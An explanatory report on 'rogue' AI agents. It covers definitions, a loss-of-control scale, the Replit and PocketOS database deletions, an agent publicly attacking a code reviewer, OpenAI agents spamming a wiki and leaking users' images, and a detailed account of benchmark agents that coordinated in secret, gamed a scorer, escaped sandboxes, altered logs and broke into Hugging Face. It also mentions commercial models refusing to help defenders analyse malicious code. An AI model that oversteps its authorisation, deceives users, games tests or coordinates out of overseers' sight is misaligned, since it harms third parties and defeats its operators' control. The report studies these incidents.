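# Rogue AI agents and large-scale harm: how it could happen, and what would make the public and governments act

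## What makes an AI agent rogue, and what counts as large-scale harm

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent asked to repair a program or chase unpaid invoices keeps working, sometimes for hours, and changes things in the world as it goes. The Associated Press added the term to its stylebook in May 2026, for systems "designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution", according to Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*.

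In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computers that nobody had asked them to access, and the press called them "rogue". Could such agents cause a disaster, and what damage would lead governments to write new rules? The answers depend a good deal on what counts as "rogue" and as large-scale harm.

### How an agent acts, and why it goes wrong

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The model can only write, so a second program gives it a list of tools and scans its output for commands. When the model writes a command, such as one to open a file, the second program runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, and the process repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or a person stops it. The commands can reach only what the agent's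 credentials allow. These credentials are passwords and tokens, which are strings of characters that work like keys. An agent with read-only access can view a customer list but would need broader access, such as an administrator's, to erase it.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) distinguishes between the developer, who builds the system and sets its standing instructions, the operator, who supplies the credentials and decides where the agent runs, and the user, who makes the request. In its example, an agent handles a customer complaint. The user wanted a draft reply, the operator had connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer had set it to send messages without asking. If the agent sends out private information, no single instruction explains why it did so.

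The most familiar reason an agent goes wrong is a badly specified task. *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience* (Trent, 2026) compares this to a GPS that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and has no rule about staying on roads, so it may choose a route through a park. Researchers call this specification gaming.

Training can produce a similar result even when the instructions are good. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries many things and the training process strengthens whatever earns a reward, often for passing an automatic test. The test only approximates what the developers want. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a study by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a simple video game. When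 they moved the coin to the middle of the level, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which until then had earned the same reward. By the same logic, an agent trained to make a coding test pass may learn to tamper with the test.

An agent's access determines how much damage it can do. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, hit a credential problem, found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database. As Brinsa points out, the agent broke its written safety rules but never exceeded the access it had. A model processes written rules as text alongside its task and may not follow them, while withholding a key blocks the actions that require it whether or not the model follows the rules.

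### Where the line runs

In this report, a rogue agent is an AI agent that takes consequential actions which its developer, operator and user neither intended nor authorised. It need not be malicious or conscious. If any of those people wanted the action, the agent was that person's tool and does not count as rogue. An action is authorised if someone responsible had already agreed to that kind of action, explicitly or by clear implication. An agent is not authorised to use a login merely because the login works or because no rule forbids trying it.

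Misuse is harm in which the AI does what a malicious person asked of it. The legislative findings in SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, similarly separate "malicious uses" from "malfunctions" (enacted text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Hijacked agents are harder to classify. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them. OWASP (2025), a software-security body, lists "Rogue Agents" among its ten chief risks for agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* explains that category as agents "drifting or being compromised" so that they do harm beyond their intended scope, which includes hijacked agents. Here they count as misuse, because a malicious person chose the harm.

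Rogue behavior also differs from an ordinary software fault. A payroll program with the wrong tax rate underpays everybody in the same way every month until someone corrects it. A rogue agent's model generates the harmful step as it runs, rather than following code someone wrote, and might generate a different step from the same request tomorrow. The two can occur together, since a rogue episode often depends on an ordinary fault, such as a misconfigured network.

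The most extreme case is an AI takeover of humanity. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design still better machines, and later theorists argued that almost any final goal would give such a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also recount two endings described by the researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems gradually accumulate influence until people can no longer compete with them, and in the other there is a sudden breakdown. But an agent can be rogue without superhuman intelligence or a drive for power. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of that summer's incidents, found agents fixed on completing the task they were doing, with no sign of any broader goal.

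Loss of control falls between the deleted database and the end of human rule, and its definitions vary. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define it as a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* covers situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. A US Senate bill of September 2025 used a broader definition that included behaviour contrary to human instruction, which on its face would cover the PocketOS case. In this report, a loss-of-control incident is an event in which the people responsible for an AI system could not, for a time, prevent or stop its unwanted actions. A rogue agent can therefore still be under control, for example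 if someone sees it start working on the wrong files and shuts it off.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a bookkeeping firm asks an agent to find out why the nightly invoices have stopped and get them going again. The agent traces the error to some duplicate customer records and deletes the entire customer table, which makes the error go away. The firm had given the agent an administrator's key, so nothing blocked the deletion, but nobody had agreed to it, so the agent is rogue. If the owner had typed "delete whatever you need to", the deletion would have been authorised, though foolishly. If a backup restores the table in five minutes, the deletion has little consequence, and "rogue" starts to seem too strong a word.

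Suppose a criminal directs an agent to write to pensioners in the name of their bank and empty their accounts. The developer's terms forbid this, but it is misuse rather than rogue behavior because the criminal intended every step, however much of the work the agent did alone. If the agent also disabled a hospital's records system while searching for account numbers, and the criminal had no interest in that system, that part of the damage would be rogue.

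Finally, suppose a market-research company asks its agent for a competitor's sales figures. When public sources run out, the agent finds a weak password on the competitor's server, breaks in, and puts the figures into a table. The agent is rogue even though it delivered what the user asked for, because a request for figures doesn't give it permission to break in. Of the three examples, this is the closest to the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 while working on a security test. It may also be the hardest to catch, because the result looks like good work to the user.

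### The dispute over the word

Many people who follow AI closely want to stop using the word "rogue". In the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli argues that companies avoid accountability for flaws people designed into software when they describe it in human terms, and that journalists help them by borrowing the language. Navaroli describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by knowing that the password was a surname and room number, which nobody would call escaping containment. The column also cites the Associated Press's warning that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend sentences that assign agency to the people who use a system. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the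 word lets companies like OpenAI escape blame, because their agents' actions were unexpected but, as far as Higgins could tell, nobody had restricted those actions.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, supports this camp. In September 2026 he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, reports his position that human operators must answer for what happens. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, agrees that consumer-protection liability covers agents' actions. According to Brinsa, Ferguson also said that when companies had blamed a system that slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions.

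That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent broke explicit rules. IST's analysts describe another case, in which an internal OpenAI model was explicitly told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Defenders of the word "rogue" want a name for agents that do what they were told not to do. They mostly use the word without arguing for it, as OWASP does when it applies it to agents that show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Anthropic defends human vocabulary on other grounds. It describes its model Claude in terms such as "virtue" because it expects the model's reasoning to draw on the human concepts in its training text. That argument is about how to train a model, so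 it gives little help to a reporter choosing a headline.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), an essay by Archer with Nobel Suhendra, argues on philosophical grounds that a truly general intelligence would question a plan once the world had shown it to be absurd. On this view, language models only extend a plot already in motion, so the incidents show the limits of AI's generality rather than rebellion. That may explain why agents take actions nobody authorised, but the incidents still did damage, including the loss of a database. Glyn Moody's Techdirt article *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism but treats the incidents as serious, which suggests that the disagreement is mostly about blame. "Rogue" is a fair description of an action that nobody authorised, but it becomes an excuse when a company offers it as the explanation, because someone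 still gave the agent access.

### Degrees of lost control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues grade the danger in five levels above a baseline of normal operation. They look for seven warning behaviours: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, wrongly learned goals (as in the coin game) and gradual drift from safe behaviour.

| Level | Name | What marks it |
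|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Warning behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3 | High | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more warning behaviours in one system; growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents; three or more warning behaviours in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; actions that undermine safety mechanisms |
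| 5 | Emergency | Containment and other controls fail; corrections have no effect; harm at scale |

The important boundary lies between Levels 3 and 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), Verma bases it on whether the situation can, in theory, be reversed. At Level 3 the operators can still intervene by withdrawing the agent's keys, returning to an earlier version of the model and restoring the backups. These steps assume that the operators can see what the agent did, which concealment undermines, and that the off switch works, which interference with safety mechanisms undermines. Beyond Level 3, according to the scale's designers, nobody can return the system to a safe state without destructive measures, and by then it may be running in many places. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the similar idea of persistence,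 which is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun.

The scale can be hard to apply. In August 2026 IST's analysts placed the summer's incidents at Level 2, but one of them seems to belong higher. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an agent created fake online identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. IST's analysts found unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in that case, which would put it at Level 3 at least, and arguably Level 4, if the scale is read literally. The best argument for Level 2 is that nothing irreversible had happened, since the programmer refused the code and the UK institute found no resulting harm.

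### How much harm is large-scale

The IST levels measure how far people have lost control of an agent, which indicates little about how much damage it does. An agent could ruin a bank while only briefly out of control. SB 53 sets a threshold for the damage. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage. All of that harm must come from "a single incident" in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

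Large-scale harm here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. This definition takes only the numbers from the statute, which concerns risks that have yet to materialise and models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A smaller model that poisoned a town's water would also count here.

The figures are arbitrary. An earlier draft set the threshold for harm to people at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Property in the final law includes intangible property but not a fall in a company's share value, so a market panic after an AI incident would not by itself meet the threshold. The wording is less clear on whether a week of lost trade counts as "loss of property".

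The words "single incident" cause the larger omission. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, mentions an Australian gym-goer who lost a place on a waiting list to somebody else's AI assistant, a harm too small to prompt an inquiry. But suppose 20 million households let agents manage their bills, and each agent, through some quirk of training, overpays by $60 a year. The total loss is $1.2 billion, which is above the statutory sum, but it consists of 20 million small errors made on different days. This is called diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly over many people that no single loss attracts attention. Raising or lowering the dollar figure would not solve the problem, because the threshold applies to each incident separately and most of the households would never know they had lost anything.

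## The damage agents had done to firms and people by late 2026

By December 2026 rogue agents had deleted companies' data, posted users' images online and filled other people's websites with junk. The worst case OpenAI had found among its own models was the July attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The other well-documented cases did less damage, often because somebody recovered the data or turned the agent away.

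### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing in the live system, but the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, was impossible, and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated this as fact. The software blogger Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, pointed out that the company had backups and promised a refund. The lasting damage was some lost time for Lemkin and considerable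 harm to Replit's reputation.

PocketOS, the car-rental software company, came closer to losing its data for good. On 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of its system. The agent found a key in an unrelated file that also worked on the live system. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent erased the live database and the backups stored with it in a single command.

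The rental companies suffered too, although they had never dealt with the agent. They ran their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking through PocketOS. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some could not operate without it. The cloud host, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backup. According to Tom's Hardware, it had restored the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Railway also applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely.

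The public record of the case is not fully reliable. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The data was later recovered. The outage figure may be a misreading of Crane's post, which gave a 30-hour timeline of events, and the news that the data was back came three days after the deletion.

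Both founders also published the agents' apologies, and Crane's title calls one a confession. These messages are poor evidence of why the agents acted as they did. A model writes by continuing the text in front of it, and an apology is a likely continuation of an angry message from a customer. Replit's agent both apologized and made a false statement about the rollback after the same deletion. A log of the commands an agent ran is much better evidence.

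Smaller deletions have drawn less attention. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was only trying it out. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has a report that Anthropic's Claude Code deleted production data at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a paper that replays real incidents, cites an account by the community's founder, Alexey Grigorev. Unlike Crane, Grigorev describes the deletion in the first person; his title is "How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS". AWS is Amazon's cloud service, so the lasting cost seems to have been a higher hosting bill.

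### Two volunteers who turned agents away

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library that programmers use to draw charts. In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a small change to make the code run faster, and Shambaugh closed the request. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written calling Shambaugh prejudiced. In the post, which 404 Media quotes, the agent complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping.

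The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to a follow-up post preserved by Longterm Wiki, the operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent stayed online for six days after the attack on Shambaugh, and the operator did not explain why.

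If the operator wanted the attack, this was misuse and the agent was not rogue. The main evidence that the operator didn't want it is the word of an anonymous person. 404 Media is wary of stories like this one. It calls the author an "alleged AI agent" and recalls that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, came from humans posing as AI. Willison thought the agent was autonomous enough to have responded by itself, which is plausible, since such a system can easily write a blog post. But an operator who leaves an agent running for six days after it has attacked someone is responsible for those six days, whoever started the attack.

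The affair harmed Shambaugh's reputation, though he lost no money or data. Reputations can't be restored from a backup, as data can. The technology site Ars Technica later withdrew an article about the affair because it contained quotes that an AI had made up.

The other volunteer was the programmer who refused malicious code from an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was running in a test. The agent, built on an Anthropic model, invented and used false identities without being asked to. Because the programmer refused the code, there was no damage to repair. In both cases an unpaid reviewer kept an agent's code out of software that other people install. Shambaugh was publicly attacked for rejecting a harmless improvement, which could discourage people from reviewing code.

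### OpenAI's agents on other people's websites

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, as a message board. OpenAI had been assessing the agents on a set of tasks, and they exchanged tips on how to cheat. They made more than 15,000 edits, which went unnoticed until late August (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*).

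OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters published the story on 4 September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees had known for weeks and said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than the accusation against its executives. The wiki's owners had to clean up the cluttered site, though the original text was probably recoverable because wikis usually keep earlier versions of their pages.

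Five days after the Reuters story, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported further cases found by independent researchers. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed more activity, and by then it had notified dozens of third parties. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists types of activity including getting past access controls, using exposed credentials, and "agent spam", OpenAI's term for posts on other people's sites that may alter information there and need cleaning up.

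The damage varied considerably in severity. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026), agents used public keys to read US Census data and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Neither sounds very harmful. According to *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026), agents also reportedly created nearly a million web links containing encoded information. OpenAI paused training and expected its review to take months.

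The same disclosure covered 53 cases in which agents had uploaded ChatGPT users' images to outside websites. The agents were working in OpenAI's research environment, where they had access to data for training and testing models. According to the company's account in The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), the users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, and a filter was supposed to break the link between each image and its owner. The company also said that the agents shared the images through links that were not publicly accessible, and that the hosting sites had since taken down most of the images.

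The number of leaked images is uncertain. Many headlines said 53, but The Brussels Times points out that OpenAI's "53 cases" could also mean 53 users with several pictures each. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. If they did, those people lost some privacy, and removing the images does not retrieve any copies people have already made. A user who lets a company train on a photograph also hasn't agreed to its publication.

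Other companies besides OpenAI had agents that leaked information. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) mentions coding agents that uploaded companies' internal screenshots to GitHub, and an OpenAI agent that published a secret access key there while trying to obtain another team's work. The research organisation Transluce collects reports of agents' activity on the public internet. Its *Incident Investigations* in October 2026 described agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark tests, but did not establish that any had succeeded. The investigators could not identify the model or the operator in another case, which involved a series of searches through old newspapers.

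### What the incident databases count

Several organisations have tried to count such events. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 since 2022 when Mawson wrote about it in October 2026. It covers unauthorised deletions, intrusions into computer systems, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. It therefore mixes harms, such as lost data, with warning signs, such as an agent interfering with its off switch, which may harm nobody.

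METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compiled a separate list of incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, whether or not anyone suffered a loss. METR grades each case on deception and on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task.

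Two broader lists have many more entries. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security, counts 188 cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records and separates "realized harm" from "demonstrated capability". It lists the Replit deletion as realized harm. In a June 2025 experiment, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. The registry lists this as demonstrated capability because no customer is known to have suffered from it.

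| List | Entries | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 | Incidents since 2022 involving autonomous agents |
| METR | 44 | Agents acting clearly against the user's intention, with or without harm |
| Cyera | 188 | Damage by agents where no attacker was involved |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | 487 | Agent failures disclosed from 2022 to 2026, both real harm and demonstrations |

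The largest figure is sixteen times the smallest, mostly because the lists count different things. One of the best-known episodes of 2026 shows why the definition of rogue behaviour matters. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic told an early version of its Mythos model to try to break out of a sandbox, and the model succeeded and found a way to email a researcher about it. The escape demonstrated a worrying ability, but it was not itself rogue behaviour, because Anthropic had asked for it.

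The lists also depend heavily on who publishes. Of METR's 44 incidents, 18 came from its own tests, and two came from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards, which are reports on how a model behaved before release, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen concerned a single model, Mythos Preview. A company that published nothing would add nothing to that part of the list, so the counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. The list also does not include Replit or PocketOS, whose founders made their losses public themselves. METR's list and the Vienna database may therefore overlap very little, and adding their totals would be meaningless.

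METR's findings on severity are fairly reassuring. Twenty-five of the incidents combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents. But people find incidents largely by reading logs, so they would be less likely to find one in which the agent had erased its traces. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

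Many cases probably go unreported. The DseWiki edits sat on a public website for months before anyone noticed, and researchers then found a dozen more sites within a week of the story. As of September 2026, no US law required OpenAI to disclose such events. A firm that restores a deleted table from last night's backup has little reason to tell anyone. The public knows about PocketOS because Crane chose to write about it.

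The reports that do get filed often lack detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and so cannot show what caused an incident. Errors can also arise after an incident is reported. MIT publishes severity ratings for entries in the AI Incident Database, but a language model assigns them based on what the public and experts have submitted.

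Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often agents fail, because that also depends on how many tasks they carried out in the same period. Airline safety statistics divide accidents by flights, which shows that flying has become safer even as the number of flights has grown. Thirty failures in a million agent tasks would be one in about 33,000, a rate that would alarm a bank. Thirty in ten billion would be one in about 333 million, which is better than most human clerks could manage. Trends also have to be adjusted for use. If reported incidents doubled in a year while the use of agents quadrupled, agents would have become safer per task, unless firms had also become more secretive.

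### How far the losses fall below the threshold

None of the cases described here killed or seriously injured anyone, and none caused close to $1 billion in damage. PocketOS probably suffered the largest direct commercial loss among them. If the company and its customers lost $1 million in total, which is only a guess, a single incident would have to do a thousand times as much damage to reach the $1 billion threshold. Even if every record in the Agent Incident Registry were counted as a $1 million loss, including the demonstrations that caused no loss, the total would be $487 million, less than half the threshold for a single incident.

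Under-reporting is unlikely to change that conclusion. A company can hide a deleted table, but a loss of $1 billion would show up in somebody's accounts, and 50 deaths would prompt an investigation, even if investigators blamed something else at first. The exception is diffuse harm, such as the overpaid household bills, which would probably be missing from all of these lists.

The small losses are a poor measure of how badly the agents behaved. At PocketOS, the damage stayed small because the company was small and Railway recovered the data.

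## The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got much further than the one at PocketOS. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to be taking a test inside OpenAI spent a weekend breaking into Hugging Face's internal systems, and OpenAI did not find out for about a week. The agents did little lasting damage, partly because of how Hugging Face responded and partly through luck.

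### The test and the message board

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

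Many of the tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that in 30 to 40% of the programs, the stated flaw cannot be used to break in. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI let them investigate on its premises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models before the attack.

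About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. A persistent agent with an impossible task and a large computing budget can spend a long time looking for another way to pass.

Late on 8 July, one such agent found a place where it could leave notes for other agents and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages there. By 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

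OpenAI had missed earlier signs of the same behaviour, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May, and one internal team noticed some of this that month. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked out an internal software service. Staff rebuilt the service and inadvertently erased the old board. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident did not realise that the board existed or what it meant. The tests resumed on 7 July.

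Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting these flags would have earned them full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they were obtained. But the ExploitGym paper describes a check on whether the agent obtained the flag in the intended way, and the agents expected to fail it. They spent days trying to fool the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

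The agents were surprisingly well organised. One with a large remaining budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. But agents also often overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait.

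### The attack and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent retrieved private files from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. About 700 agents took part in all. Wijk and colleagues found that these included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, though some took part only briefly.

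The agents then ran commands on dozens of servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's network. At about 01:30 UTC on Sunday 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators' AI tools had identified as the main coordinators had stopped. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process shut the agents down, since none had been discussing a shared deadline. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on Monday 13 July.

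Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents running on an unknown model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had begun attacking its internal network, which set off an alarm on 19 July. The following day, OpenAI staff searching the agents' files found Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

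More detail came out over the next five weeks. Hugging Face published a technical timeline in late July, and OpenAI staff described the message boards at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August. OpenAI released its full account on 26 August, and the METR and Redwood investigators released theirs the same day. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", a term for an event short of catastrophe that reveals a greater future danger.

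### Why the agents joined

The agents already had the flags, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them were trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face initially believed that they had come to steal the test's solutions. The datasets they opened seemed to contain challenges and solutions from hacking benchmarks, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

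This conclusion rests on the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The investigators took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model label the reasons each one gave. Ninety-seven mentioned getting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Asked to choose one main reason for each agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A record of another agent's attempt could be useful for either purpose, so Hugging Face's explanation was incomplete rather than wrong.

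The agents also wrote, often plainly, that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another admitted that breaking into an outside company was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents' messages to each other seem to have influenced what they did. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although no developer, operator or user had approved the action. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, and thinks the habit of secret messaging began with that training.

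A few agents refused to take part. One wrote that the others' access to Hugging Face was "clearly unethical". In another exchange, an agent proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. The first agent obeyed, though both were using a hacked computer at the time. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Agents also interfered with some records of their own actions, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people.

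### What kept the damage small

The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, and read some operational records of searches. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data to public pages. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It reported no loss of service, though it apologised for "any disruption". It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists.

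With administrator-level access, however, the agents could have deleted data or shut down machines that customers rely on. One agent submitted a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached the live service. The attack was a near miss because it could have caused great harm.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion using a language model that sorts through security alerts. When staff then asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that they say would normally take days. They were slower to stop the attack, and the agents were inside the network for most of a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts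 so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert about this attack did not.

Hugging Face was lucky that the agents were looking for information about a scorer, which they could copy without damaging the original. If the test had rewarded agents for taking a server offline, the same access could have led to a serious outage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. One agent found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and held back, citing "huge ethical risks", though it kept using stolen credentials. Training may have produced that caution, but a company would be unwise to depend on it, because it rarely stopped the agents from doing anything else.

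The mass exit on 12 July, which nobody has explained, also looks like luck. It removed the coordinators more than a day before Hugging Face shut the agents out. The way OpenAI discovered its own role looks like luck too. The alarm of 19 July came from the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's network. Without that attack, the company might have taken much longer to connect itself to the one on Hugging Face.

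OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and in June staff had looked at a run with its own message board and let it continue.

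### How independent was the investigation?

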